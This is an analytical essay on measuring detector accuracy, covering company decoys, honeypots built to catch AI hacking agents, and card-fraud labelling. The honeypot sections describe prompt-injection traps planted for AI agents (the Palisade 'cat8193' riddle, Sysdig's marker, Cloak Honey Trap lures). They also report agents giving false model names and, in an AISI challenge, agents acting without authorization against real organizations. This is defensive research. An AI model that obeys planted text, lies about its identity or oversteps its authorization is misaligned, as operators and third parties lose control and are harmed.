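| Time spent in the decoy | How long the decoy occupies an intruder | A program leaves its connection open, or the intruder attacks real machines at the same time |
| Variety of commands | How much the defender can learn about the intruder's methods | One visitor runs a long ready-made script |
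| Resistance to recognition | How many intruders take the decoy for a real system | Intruders who recognize the decoy leave before anyone counts them |

The number of alarms is the easiest measure to misread. In the Tularosa study, each participant on a network with decoys set off more than 12,000 alarms on average, so a rise of 12,000 could mean one more intruder. Alarms also protect a network only if someone responds to them. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*, describes two exercises in which CISA testers got into a water facility and a government organization. The water facility quickly shut them out, but the government organization failed to act on the security alerts it received, so an alert from a decoy would not have helped.

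Evaluators often cite time in the decoy and variety of commands as evidence that a honeypot is realistic, on the reasonable theory that visitors who suspect a fake will leave. But a few long visits can raise the averages. If a plain honeypot and a more realistic one each receive 1,000 visits a month, every visitor to the plain one might type four commands, while on the realistic one 950 visitors type four and the other 50 type 104 each. The average is then four commands on the plain honeypot and nine on the realistic one. The defender may learn a good deal from those 50 visits, but the realistic honeypot has caught no additional visitors, and the 50 long visits may all be the work of one person or one script.

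Measuring recognition directly is more promising, though it can also mislead. *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a test by the security company Sysdig. Its researchers hid an instruction in a file on a vulnerable system, telling any AI language model that read the file to repeat a secret marker. Every AI-driven attacker they tracked repeated it. A human attacker opened the file twice, recognized the bait and carried on.

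The human's reaction shows that an attacker can open a decoy without falling for it. A log of file openings would have recorded two successes. The significance of the perfect score against AI depends on how Sysdig identified which attackers were AI. If Sysdig relied heavily on the repeated marker, the score was bound to be high, because an AI that noticed the trap and didn't repeat the marker could have been mistaken for a human.

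### Harmless alarms and the analyst's verdict

On a company network, harmless alarms often come from software designed to scan everything, such as vulnerability scanners, backup programs, antivirus tools and search tools that index file contents. Administrators also set off decoys when they tidy up old accounts. Configuration mistakes sometimes cause alarms too, as when a decoy takes over a retired printer's network address and office computers keep sending it print jobs.

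CISA advises defenders to choose tripwires that are distinct from normal behavior, which should remove many of these alarms but not all. One tripwire it suggests is an alert whenever someone runs PowerShell, a tool for controlling Windows machines by typed commands, on the computer of an employee who doesn't need it. A technician repairing that computer might well set off the alert.

In triage, an analyst quickly reviews each alarm and records it as malicious or harmless. The analyst checks which account and machine were involved, looks for other odd activity around the same time and perhaps phones the employee. Once a team has traced several alarms to its own scanner, it usually sets the system to ignore the scanner. That saves work and lowers the recorded number of false alarms, but an intruder who takes over the scanner can then open every decoy on the network unnoticed.

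These records are unreliable ground truth for calculating a decoy's precision, because analysts often base their verdict on the alarm they are supposed to check. FDD writes that any activity on the account of Jones, an invented employee, "indicates a breach", so defenders can respond at once. Andy Smith, the head of the decoy company Tracebit, makes the same inference in SC Media UK's *CISA Wants CNI Firms To Use Cyber Decoys*: "Trigger that and you know an attacker is in".

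Scoring every decoy alarm as an attack is circular, because it makes precision 100% by definition, even if the backup software caused every alarm. Treating every alarm as an attack may still be a sensible rule for responding, since locking an account for an hour does little harm compared with a break-in.

Most teams do investigate, which makes the circularity milder and harder to spot. Suppose a decoy raises 20 alarms. Analysts trace six to a scanner, find independent evidence of an intruder, such as malicious software, behind four, and cannot explain the other ten. The decoy's measured precision then depends on how they label those ten. It is 70% if they mark them as malicious on the grounds that nobody had a legitimate reason to touch the decoy, 20% if they mark them as harmless for lack of positive proof, and 40% if they leave them out.

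One remedy is to have a second analyst decide which sessions look hostile without knowing which ones raised an alarm. The analyst would receive the records surrounding each alarm, with every trace of the decoy removed, mixed with records from sessions that raised no alarm. The alarm then can't influence the judgment used to score it, and the sessions without alarms give some idea of what the decoys miss.

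Blind review, in which the analyst can't see the decoy alarm, introduces a different error. Companies install decoys largely to catch intruders who use real passwords and ordinary tools, and whose other activity therefore looks normal. The analyst may well label such an intruder harmless, and the decoy would then be marked down for a correct detection that nothing else on the network could have made. Ordinary triage probably scores decoys too high and blind review too low, so doing both on a sample of alarms would at least show how much the score depends on the analyst's method.

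### Scoring by consequences

Another approach is to measure what the decoys changed instead of judging who was hostile. A company buys decoys to reduce damage, so one that raises many correct alarms without doing so is not worth much. A company could also use outcomes to compare decoys with other defenses, such as better backups. Outcomes include effects that never appear in an alarm log, such as an intruder slowing down or giving up.

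Scoring decoys should also account for the work they create for defenders. Zeltser quotes Josh Zelonis, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who explained companies' lukewarm interest in decoys in 2018 by saying "it's just something else on their network that they have to deal with". Zeltser thinks that whether decoys catch on this time will depend on how much attention defenders can spare.

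The objection to scoring decoys by consequences is that the loss a decoy prevented depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. Suppose a decoy exposes an intruder at a company where a serious breach would cost $5 million. If ordinary monitoring had a 60% chance of stopping the intruder in time, and an intruder it missed had an even chance of finding nothing valuable, the expected saving is $1 million, not the $5 million a vendor might claim. Both probabilities are guesses, and the estimate depends on them as much as on anything the company measured.

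Wasted attacker time seems easier to observe, and CISA's guidance lists it among the things decoys can achieve. Tracebit's *CISA's new decoy guidance* gives an example from Cresta, a customer that told its testers during a planned security test that it had deployed Tracebit's decoys. Cresta reported that the testers doubled the length of their engagement. Tracebit says this illustrates how knowing about decoys can change an attacker's approach.

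The longer engagement may be a sign that the decoys worked, but the result comes from one team with no comparison group, and a vendor's customer reported it. The testers could have wasted the extra days worrying about traps, or used them to attack more carefully. For automated attacks, an hour in a decoy barely delays the attacker if the same program is working on a thousand other targets. The time counts as wasted only if the attacker would otherwise have done something harmful with it, which is again a claim about what didn't happen.

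### Placing decoys at random

Researchers can't observe how much damage a particular company would have suffered without its decoys, but they can estimate this for a group. They would randomly choose half of a set of comparable organizations to get decoys now and give the rest decoys a year later. Because the choice is random, both groups should face about the same mix of intruders, including those nobody detects. If the group with decoys suffers less damage that year, and the difference is too large to be luck, researchers can conclude that the decoys are the likely cause without deciding whether any particular visitor was hostile.

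Researchers need to compare the groups with and without decoys on an outcome that both would notice without their help, such as stolen money, a shutdown or a ransom demand. They can't use the number of intrusions detected, because the group with decoys should detect more even if it suffers the same damage.

Events like these are rare, so the trial has to be large. If 10% of organizations without decoys have a serious incident in a year and decoys halve that, a trial needs about 870 organizations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. If only 1% have an incident, it needs more than 9,000. With the NCSC's 121 participants and the 10% rate, there would be about six incidents in the group without decoys and three in the group with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A national program that hopes to place two million honeytokens might be large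 enough if it spreads them over enough organizations, since the sample size is the number of organizations rather than the number of honeytokens.

A smaller trial could send hired testers to every participating organization and compare how often they reach a target. If they succeed at 60% of the organizations without decoys and 35% of those with them, about 120 organizations would be enough to detect the difference. However, hired testers may not behave like criminals.

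Random placement can also mislead if decoys push attackers from one company to another. Smith told SC Media UK that he wants attackers to "move on to another target". Suppose two groups of companies would each suffer 50 attacks, and decoys in one group drive ten attacks to the other. The trial would record 40 attacks on the group with decoys and 60 on the group without, an apparent reduction of a third, although the total is still 100. A company with decoys might be happy with that result, but the NCSC should not be, because it wants to make the whole country a harder target. Researchers could check for this effect by giving decoys to a quarter of the companies in some industries and three quarters in others, then comparing how often the companies without decoys are attacked.

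Within a single company, random placement can answer narrower questions. A defender could create pairs of decoy folders, one with a tempting name such as "Payroll" and the other with a dull name such as "Printer drivers", and randomly assign their locations. Software that opens everything will open both equally often, so extra alarms on the tempting folders must come largely from visitors who choose what to open. Those visitors will include both intruders and employees curious about their colleagues' pay.

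## A public honeypot for AI hacking agents

A decoy server on the open internet gets far more visitors than a decoy folder inside a company, and most of them are simple programs that try common passwords on every machine they can reach. In late 2024, Palisade Research tried to find out how many were AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out each step. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) reports 8,130,731 hacking attempts in about three months, or about 90,000 a day, of which eight came from potential AI agents. The trial took place at an early stage of AI hacking, and the researchers tuned it on agents that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

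### Planted text and response time

The researchers used a modified version of Cowrie, a free program that imitates a server accepting remote logins. They put it at ten internet addresses in various countries, gave it weak passwords, and registered domain names for it that hinted at government defense work. They also got it listed on Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected machines.

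To distinguish AI agents from ordinary bots, the researchers planted text that visitors could act on only if they understood it. This technique is called prompt injection, in which someone other than the user inserts instructions into what a language model reads. The text appeared in the login message, in files and in the output of common commands. One version mentioned a secret command, "cat8193", which had to be followed by the name of the first US president, so a visitor who typed "cat8193 /Washington" had evidently understood the text. The server then displayed a request for a poem about the visitor's original purpose, to try to elicit its operator's instructions.

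Humans can answer that riddle too, so Palisade used response time as a second signal. In its tests, agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary bots were as fast as the agents, so Palisade still needed the planted text to rule them out.

One visitor followed the planted instruction with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, though it never revealed its own instructions. Another followed it but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect that this visitor was a person. Palisade calls a visitor "potential" if it passes the text test and "confirmed" if it also passes the timing test, so the eight potential agents apparently include this suspected human.

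The honeypot kept running after the trial. By December 2025 the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, three of which accounted for ten of the detections, so there may have been seven operators or fewer. By early 2026 the total had passed 21 million attempts, with no change in the number of potential or confirmed agents, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) in a report on detecting offensive AI agents for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

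### Eight alarms in eight million attempts

If no AI agent visited during the three-month trial, and the text test had a specificity of 99.9999%, meaning it wrongly flagged one attempt in a million, the expected number of false alarms would be 8,130,731 × 0.000001, or about eight. False alarms alone could therefore account for the entire result.

Nobody knows the real false-positive rate. It may well be lower for bots, because a script is very unlikely to send "cat8193 /Washington" by accident. Curious humans are the more likely source of error, and eight of them in three months would account for every alarm.

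To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million, the researchers would need about three million attempts known not to come from AI, without a single false alarm. Even a rate of one in a million could have produced eight false alarms in the trial. Showing that the expected number was below one would take about 24 million such attempts. They would have to come from many different visitors, since a script that connects thousands of times behaves the same way each time. One address alone made 156,368 of the attempts on the dashboard. In Reworr's post *Hunting for AI Hackers*, the team said it planned to measure the method's accuracy, precision and recall (sensitivity), but the December 2025 dashboard still showed only counts.

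A second signal can help a great deal, but how much depends on whether the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose the timing test wrongly classifies one in 100 non-AI visitors as an AI. If non-AI visitors who fool the text test are no more likely to be fast than other non-AI visitors, the expected number of false alarms falls from eight to 0.08. If half of them are also fast, about four false alarms remain, and if all of them are fast, the second test removes none. Correlated errors cause the same problem in tuberculosis testing.

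Even if the two tests' errors were independent, adding the timing test would not have helped much on Palisade's servers. Most ordinary bots respond in under 1.7 seconds, so the timing test wrongly passes more than half of the non-AI traffic, and more than four of the eight false alarms would remain. The timing test is useful only if most of the visitors who fool the text test are humans, who respond slowly. That is plausible and fits the later count, in which 11 of the 14 visitors who responded to the text failed the timing test. However, some of those 11 may have been slow AI agents, and a person who pastes in a prepared answer could pass both tests.

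### Why the count is not a prevalence

Reworr's post calculates an "AI attack rate" of about 0.0001% from the detections and concludes that AI hacking agents are real but rare. But this rate counts alarms, some of which may be false, and leaves out every agent that didn't respond to the planted text. If the text caught only one agent in a hundred, eight correct alarms would mean 800 agents.

An agent might not respond because it recognizes the server as a fake. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an AI agent called Rouxii correctly identified freely available honeypot programs 97% of the time when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19% of the time when they didn't. Cowrie is one of the best-known programs of this kind.

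The word "confirmed" is also misleading, because it means only that a visitor passed both tests. No operator admitted to running an agent, and no AI company matched a session to its own records. Such confirmation is occasionally possible. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the attacker's model from logs and configuration files the attacker had accidentally exposed.

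In September 2025, while Palisade's honeypot was running, Anthropic discovered a group using its Claude Code agent against about 30 organizations. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group and estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic found the campaign because it could see what its own customers were doing. Attackers with chosen targets have little reason to log in to a weakly protected server they know nothing about. Mittelsteadt and colleagues read Palisade's low numbers as a sign that autonomous agents are "not yet a significant force". They also note that the honeypot received only a narrow slice of traffic, and this caveat seems better supported than their conclusion.

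Planted instructions have also become easier for agents to spot. Pasquini and colleagues had agents running on five recent models attack a decoy whose text asked them to report which model they were. The wording followed the "important message" template that Palisade had used. Across 30 runs, the agents sent 27 replies with blank or false names and never gave a true one. In the 21 runs that the researchers could examine for suspicion, every agent recognized the text as a prompt injection, and 12 also called the machine a trap. Even a blank or false reply might be enough to reveal an AI, but the defender would then be watching an agent that can tell it has been noticed.

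### Traps tested on known agents

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) avoided the problem of unknown visitors by launching the attackers themselves. They used three agents built for penetration testing, the practice of breaking into a system to find its weaknesses, and ran each on four models from 2024. Most of the text they planted contained false information rather than instructions. Some of it hid real weaknesses, some lured the agent into revealing itself, and some stalled it, as with three files that each refer the reader to the next one for a password.

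In the first experiment, the researchers inserted each of 249 false messages into 17 kinds of material that a penetration tester would normally read, such as web pages, log files and file names, which gave 4,233 test items. An item succeeded if the false information got into the agent's notes or if the agent behaved as the researchers intended. Another language model judged the results. The average success rate ranged from 55% with GPT-4o to 68% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As in Honeyquest, the attackers were shown every planted item and did not have to find it.

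In the second experiment, one of the agents, PentestGPT running on GPT-4o, attacked each of 11 practice machines three times without defenses and three times with ten planted items. It completed the initial break-in in 14 of the 33 undefended runs and in none of the 33 defended ones. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe this as protecting 11 machines with a 100% success rate. The effect is large, but the agent never broke into four of those machines even without defenses, so the experiment shows the defense preventing break-ins on seven.

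They also tested agents that knew about the defenses. Adding a warning to GPT-4o's instructions cut the planted text's success rate from 84% to 1%, but the agent then also rejected 94% of the harmless material, which made it nearly useless for hacking. A newer model might be better at telling planted text from harmless material.

The 55% to 68% success rates do not supply the missing sensitivity for Palisade's honeypot, so they do not justify scaling its eight correct alarms up to 12 to 15 agents. Success in these experiments meant misleading an agent, which need not raise an alarm, and most of the planted text was of a different kind from Palisade's. The unknown agents on the internet may also run on other models or have human operators who step in when they get stuck, whereas Ayzenshteyn and colleagues assumed no human would step in. Like the Tularosa study, the experiments included only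 attackers of a known kind, so they give no false-positive rate.

### Whether the visitor is an AI and whether it is hostile

Palisade's two signals are evidence that a visitor is an AI, not that the visitor is hostile. A simple password-guessing bot may be hostile without being an AI, and an AI agent that logs in with a guessed password could type the same commands whether it belongs to a criminal, a researcher or a student trying out a new tool.

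A legitimate tester and a criminal could even be using the same program. In *ARTEX Honeypots*, David (2026) describes ARTEX, a freely available AI agent for penetration testing that criminals also use. The security firm NebuSec built seven honeypots against it. In lab tests, six of them ran NebuSec's code inside the agent's working environment in 33 of 36 runs, and the seventh did so in all eight of its runs. These traps exploit how ARTEX works, so they should affect a legitimate tester's copy the same way as a criminal's.

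An agent can also attack when its operator means no harm. In July 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge for AI agents 122 times. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people or organizations. If one of those agents had attacked a honeypot, the honeypot would have recorded a real attack by an AI agent, even though the operator was trying to make AI safer. Whether to count that agent as hostile depends on whether "intent" means the operator's aim or the agent's.

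Palisade requested a poem to try to learn about intent, since an agent's instructions might reveal what its operator wanted. But even a complete copy of the instructions might not establish the operator's intent. A criminal has good reason to tell the agent that the target's owner has approved the attack, because the model might otherwise refuse.

### What defenders can detect in 2026

Defenders have become better at recognizing AI visitors and identifying which model they use. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that ask for identifying details as an ordinary step toward the agent's goal, such as getting a password. One service requires the model's name before it opens a connection. In a comparison with planted instructions, this approach obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs. Two of the services also made agents write short texts, such as a reason for a change. Using both the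 declared name and the writing style, the researchers identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time.

The researchers then told agents running on six models to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. The accuracy of identifying the model by its declared name fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identifying it by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. The style test works only for models whose writing the defender has already collected. A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attacks, including one by an agent that said it was a DeepSeek model the researchers had not tested. They cannot independently verify that claim, and in the lab nearly a third of runs included at least one false name.

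*AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a visitor to one of the tens of thousands of decoys that Amazon runs. Within 348 milliseconds, the visitor read the descriptions of the decoy's invented tools and picked the one that returned passwords. It then carried out 94 actions without a typing error. Amazon concluded that the visitor was an AI agent. That is probably right, because nobody could have written a script for tools that existed only on the decoy, although a script that searched for the word "credentials" might have made the same first choice. Neither the speed nor the accuracy is evidence of who sent the agent or why.

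Mittelsteadt and colleagues list three separate questions: whether activity comes from an AI agent, whether the agent is staying within its authorized limits, and whether its behavior is malicious. In May 2026 they wrote that defenders knew almost nothing about how to recognize offensive agents, and that policymakers had almost no data on how common such agents were. They expect these agents to get harder to spot as they vary their methods, slow down to look human, and blend in with the AI agents companies use for their own work.

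Inside a company, they propose placing decoy files where none of the company's agents is supposed to work. An agent that opens one has exceeded its authorization, if the company has defined the limits clearly. But they give three possible reasons why it might do so: an outsider has hijacked the agent, an insider has reconfigured it, or it has drifted beyond its task on its own.

They propose giving agents digital identities, which operators of critical infrastructure could check when an agent connects to find out who is responsible for it. This would help a power company trace a misbehaving agent to a legitimate operator, but a criminal's agent would probably have no identity or a stolen one.

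## Fraud records with missing, late and wrong labels

Banks that look for card fraud can rely on customer complaints, which people who run decoys usually lack. A cardholder who finds a strange charge on her statement generally knows whether she made it, and her answer doesn't depend on how the bank's fraud detector scored the payment. Banks therefore use complaints as the reference standard, which they treat as true when they score a detector. They label a payment as fraud if somebody reports it as fraud, and as legitimate otherwise.

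### From authorization to label

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a $300 phone online. The shop's bank sends the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the cardholder's bank, called the issuer. The issuer approves or declines the payment within seconds, based partly on a detector's score. If it approves, the shop ships the phone. When the cardholder notices the charge, she disputes it, and the issuer files a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop. The chargeback serves as the fraud label. *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy* (Dhama, 2026) gives 30 to 120 days as the typical wait for such a label.

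If a bank declines a payment, nobody loses money and nobody complains, so the bank may never learn whether it stopped a thief or a legitimate customer. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn down, who never get the chance to repay.

Approved frauds can go unlabeled too. The cardholder may overlook a small charge, or the issuer may absorb the loss without filing anything, and the payment then stays in the records as legitimate. A fraud also counts as legitimate if its chargeback hasn't arrived by the time the bank tests its detector. The bank could use only older records, but fraudsters change their methods, so it most needs to learn from recent payments. A fraudster who knows which payments take longest to dispute, such as those that cross borders,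 can also concentrate on them.

Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, follows 10,000 hypothetical frauds through this process. Issuers decline 4,000 of them, nobody reports another 2,000, and 1,500 labels arrive after the bank trains its next detector. Of the 2,500 labels that arrive in time, about 200 are wrong, which leaves the bank with correct labels for 23% of the frauds. Dhama, who works at Mastercard, invented these numbers for illustration, so they are not evidence of how much fraud real banks miss. His more general point, which doesn't depend on the numbers, is that the remaining labels come disproportionately from frauds that are easy to recognize and from issuers that report promptly.

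### What hidden fraud does to a score

Suppose a bank tests a detector on 100,000 approved payments without letting it block any. Of these, 1,000 are fraud, but 400 of the frauds are labelled "legitimate" because nobody reported them. The detector flags 800 frauds and 990 of the 99,000 honest payments. Its true sensitivity is 80%, its false-positive rate is 1% and its precision is 45%. The bank can't calculate these figures, because it can only compare the flags with its labels.

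The table shows what the bank would measure in two situations. In one, the detector finds hidden and labeled frauds equally well. In the other, it finds labeled frauds more reliably, which is likely if the bank trained it on past labels.

| | Truth | Finds both kinds equally often | Finds labeled frauds more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled frauds flagged | – | 480 of 600 | 560 of 600 |
| Hidden frauds flagged | – | 320 of 400 | 240 of 400 |
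| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 93% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1.32% | 1.24% |
| Precision | 45% | 27% | 31% |

Measured precision is distorted most, because every unlabeled fraud that the detector catches is counted as a false alarm. Measured sensitivity is correct if the detector catches labeled and unlabeled frauds at the same rate, since the 600 labeled frauds are then a representative sample of all 1,000. If it catches labeled frauds at a higher rate, the bank can think it is missing one fraud in 15 when it is actually missing one in five.

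Errors like these can also make a bank choose the wrong detector. Suppose a rival detector flags 480 of the labeled frauds and 360 of the hidden ones, with the same 990 false alarms. It catches 840 frauds, 40 more than the detector in the last column. But the rival would look worse on both of the bank's measures, with a sensitivity of 80% instead of 93% and a false-positive rate of 1.36% instead of 1.24%.

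Comparisons are safer when the label errors are random. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* identifies balanced error, the average of the share of frauds missed and the false-positive rate, as a measure that still works in that case, even if nobody knows how many labels are wrong. When hidden frauds are spread at random, as in the table's middle column, the measured balanced error is 10.7% and the true one is 10.5%, and any two detectors rank in the same order on both. For many other measures, the bank needs to know the label error rates. Unreported frauds are unlikely to be a random sample, though, if only because people overlook small charges more easily than large ones.

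The example also holds only if the detector has blocked nothing. Once the bank uses the detector to decline all 1,790 flagged payments, none of them will produce a chargeback. The bank will then learn about a fraud only if it is one of the 200 that got through and somebody reports it.

### When the cardholder is lying

Some labels are wrong in the other direction. In what the industry calls friendly fraud, a cardholder buys something, keeps it and tells her bank that she never made the purchase. In one of Dhama's examples, a cardholder who denies buying a $500 gadget has an 85% chance of a refund and a 5% chance of getting caught and losing $2,000, so her expected gain is $325.

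Suppose that 200 of the honest payments in the example end in such disputes. The detector flags 1% of ordinary purchases, so it flags only two of these. The bank now has 800 payments labeled as fraud. If the detector finds hidden and labeled frauds equally often, it has flagged 482 of them. Its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, although it works as well as before. If the bank then trains the detector to catch more payments of this kind, it will turn away more honest customers.

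To a bank, a fraudulent dispute can look the same as an honest mistake. The cardholder may have forgotten the purchase, or may not know that her son used the card. Proof of delivery from the shop may establish that the purchase was real, but not whether she lied. Dhama notes that issuers often confuse fraudulent disputes with card theft because they "cannot directly observe the cardholder's intent".

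The correct label isn't obvious, because the purchase was honest but the dispute was not. Dhama's definitions count every type of fraud, including this one, as a fraudulent transaction, but his example of the gadget gives the purchase a true label of "legitimate". A bank looking for stolen cards should label the purchase legitimate, while a shop trying to avoid customers who keep both the goods and the money would prefer to label it fraudulent.

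People probably file more false disputes when they expect to get away with it, whereas clerical errors stay at much the same rate whatever the bank does. In Dhama's model of a $200 purchase, the cardholder files a false dispute 6% of the time if the bank would catch 15% of such disputes, and 92% of the time if it would catch 2%. Dhama picked both catch rates for illustration and set the cost of filing a false dispute at $5, which assumes that cardholders have few qualms about lying, so the 92% is not a forecast. Still, if false disputes depend at all on the chance of detection, last year's audit may give the wrong error rate for this year, for example because the bank has since added a one-click dispute button to its app.

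### Five kinds of fraud label

Dhama sorts more than 30 types of payment fraud into five classes, according to how each one comes to have a label.

| Class | Example | Source of the label | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | A thief shops with a stolen card number | The cardholder disputes the charge | Some victims never notice or report it |
| False dispute | A cardholder denies a genuine purchase | The dishonest cardholder | The label is false |
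| Bust-out | An invented customer builds up credit for months, then spends it all and disappears | The lender writes off the debt | No label exists until the money is gone |
| Merchant fraud | A gambling site disguises deposits as sales of electronics | The merchant's bank investigates | Customers don't complain, and few banks look closely |
| Scam | A victim sends money to someone who pretends to love her | The victim reports it | Many victims are ashamed or find out late |

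A single average reporting rate would fit none of these classes, so Dhama recommends estimating a separate rate for each. This is sensible, but the bank has to know which class a fraud belongs to, and theft and false disputes are the hardest to tell apart.

For scams, Dhama proves that payment data alone can leave a detector doing no better than chance. He measures performance by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fraud higher than a randomly chosen honest payment, which is 0.5 for guessing. The proof assumes that scam payments have the same mix of amounts, times, devices and locations as honest ones, because the victim makes them herself in her usual way. The result follows almost immediately from this assumption, since no method can separate two groups whose data are the same.

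How much this limit matters in practice depends on how similar scam payments are to honest ones. Dhama concedes that scam payments may more often be round sums or go to newly opened accounts. He puts the AUC at 0.52 to 0.55 with payment data alone, and at 0.85 to 0.92 if the bank also has information such as whether the customer was on the phone or sharing her screen while she paid. These figures are also illustrative, because the paper is purely theoretical. He recommends, plausibly, that a bank that wants to catch more scams collect other kinds of evidence before it builds a better model.

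Bust-outs are a clearer case of hidden intent. For months the invented customer makes real purchases and pays for them on time, so each payment is legitimate except for its aim. Dhama shows that if these accounts spend exactly as honest customers do, no detector that looks at one account at a time can pick them out. Links between the accounts may reveal them, such as opening in the same week and using the same few shops. In his model, five linked accounts are enough for almost perfect detection, provided that real groups are as closely linked as he assumes.

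Accounts that fraudsters open but never use for fraud are even harder to label. Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, describes fraudsters who open many accounts to learn which ones get past the detector, then abandon some of them. The abandoned accounts were opened with hostile intent, but the company labels them legitimate because it has no record of bad behavior.

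### Weighting the labels that arrive

If a bank knew how often fraud labels go missing, it could correct for the missing ones. In Dhama's example of 10,000 frauds, issuers approve 60%, people report two-thirds of those, and 62.5% of the reports arrive in time. That leaves 2,500 labels, or 25% of the frauds, so the bank would count each label as four frauds.

The correction in Dhama's label-recovery paper refines this idea in two ways. It estimates the chance of a label separately for each payment, so that a label counts for more where labels are scarce. It also combines the weights with a model's prediction of how likely each payment is to be fraud. In the simplest version, a payment without a label keeps its predicted value, and a payment with one gets

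estimate = prediction + (label − prediction) / chance that a label arrives

where the label is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. If the model predicts a 2% chance of fraud, the chance of a label is 25% and a fraud label arrives, the estimate is 0.02 + 0.98/0.25 = 3.94. That makes no sense as a probability for one payment, but if the assumptions hold, the average over many payments is the true fraud rate. The average also comes out right if either the predictions or the chances are accurate, so an error in one of them does no lasting harm. The full version applies the same safeguard separately to approval, reporting and delay, and Dhama calls it "triply robust" for that reason.

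Wrong labels need another correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, which is used in medicine to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here, chargebacks serve as the test. Honest payments labelled as fraud are false positives, and frauds labelled as legitimate are false negatives.

The correction works only if every kind of payment has some chance of getting a label. If an issuer declines every payment from a certain country, no weighting can recover the fraud rate there. Approval must also depend only on information that appears in the data. Dhama gives the example of an issuer with a private list of suspicious accounts. The correction would underestimate fraud among the payments this issuer declines, because the list isn't in the data.

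The hardest assumption to accept is that, among payments with the same recorded details, whether somebody reports a payment is unrelated to whether it was fraud. People report payments largely because they are fraud. If a thief and a cardholder make identical purchases from the same shop, the cardholder will normally report only the thief's. The weighting could still work if it used the share of actual frauds that people report instead, but a bank can't calculate that share from its own records because unreported frauds look like honest payments there.

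The correction can't supply the rates it uses, so the bank would need an outside source for them, such as an audit in which investigators contact a sample of cardholders. Dhama suggests audits for estimating how many labels are wrong, and recommends checking how much the answer changes if the assumptions fail. The correction is still useful because it replaces thousands of unknown labels with a few unknown rates, which a bank can estimate from a sample.

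### When a detector cleans its own labels

Another approach is to change labels that are probably wrong. Tittelfitz, who worked on fraud prevention at Amazon's cloud business, studied how this relabeling affects the false-positive rate. He assumed that some fraud is labeled legitimate but no legitimate case is labeled fraud, and that the company knows the true fraud rate, for example because experts have checked a sample. The obvious method is then to relabel cases from legitimate to fraud, starting with those that have the highest fraud scores, until the share labeled fraud matches the true rate.

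In the example of 100,000 payments, that means relabeling 400. Suppose again that the detector finds hidden and labeled frauds equally often. It has flagged 1,310 payments labeled legitimate, of which 320 are hidden frauds and 990 are honest. Flagged payments have the highest scores, so all 400 relabeled payments come from this group. That leaves 910 apparent false alarms among the 99,000 payments still labeled legitimate, so the measured false-positive rate is 0.92% instead of 1%.

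The result is 0.92% regardless of how many of the 400 were actually frauds. At most 320 were, so the bank now counts at least 80 false alarms as correct detections. The distortion grows with the amount of hidden fraud. If the number of hidden frauds exceeded the 1,310 payments in the group, the method would relabel the entire group, and the measured false-positive rate would be zero whatever the true rate.

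Tittelfitz compared all cleaning methods that arrive at the correct number of frauds, make the same number of mistakes and leave existing fraud labels alone. He proved that, among these, the method that uses the detector's own scores always gives the lowest estimate of the false-positive rate, and never one above the true rate. Most research on cleaning labels aims to reduce the total number of mistakes, but the estimate also depends on which payments are mislabeled. Relabeling an honest payment as fraud removes a false alarm from the count only if the payment had a high score.

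Tittelfitz then tested four approaches on records of new accounts at Amazon's cloud business. Accounts that the company had identified as fraudulent by January 1 of one year kept their fraud labels. He labeled those it identified later "legitimate", as they would have been on that day. He used the later, corrected labels to set the detector to true false-positive rates of 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, then checked what someone with the January labels would have measured.

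| True false-positive rate | Labels left alone | CleanLab | Vote by small models | Detector's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 4% | 7.1% | 6.6% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| 8% | 11.7% | 11.2% | 7.4% | 5.9% |

CleanLab, a free program, also uses the detector's scores, but more cautiously. It flags a label as possibly wrong only when the case scores higher than the average known fraud. For the voting method, Tittelfitz trained many weak models on separate slices of the data and used their votes to identify labels that looked wrong. These models' mistakes should depend less on the detector's scores.

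Tittelfitz considers the vote the best method because its figures are the closest to the truth, but that recommendation is doubtful at the strictest setting. A company using the vote there would believe its false-positive rate was 0.2%, when it was actually flagging five times as many honest customers as it thought. If it left the labels alone, it would believe it was flagging three times as many as it really was, and would probably make the detector less strict and let more fraud through. Which mistake is worse depends on the business. Even the "true" rates in the first column reflect only what Amazon eventually found out, so a fraudulent account that it never discovered counts as honest throughout.

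### Simulated and public data

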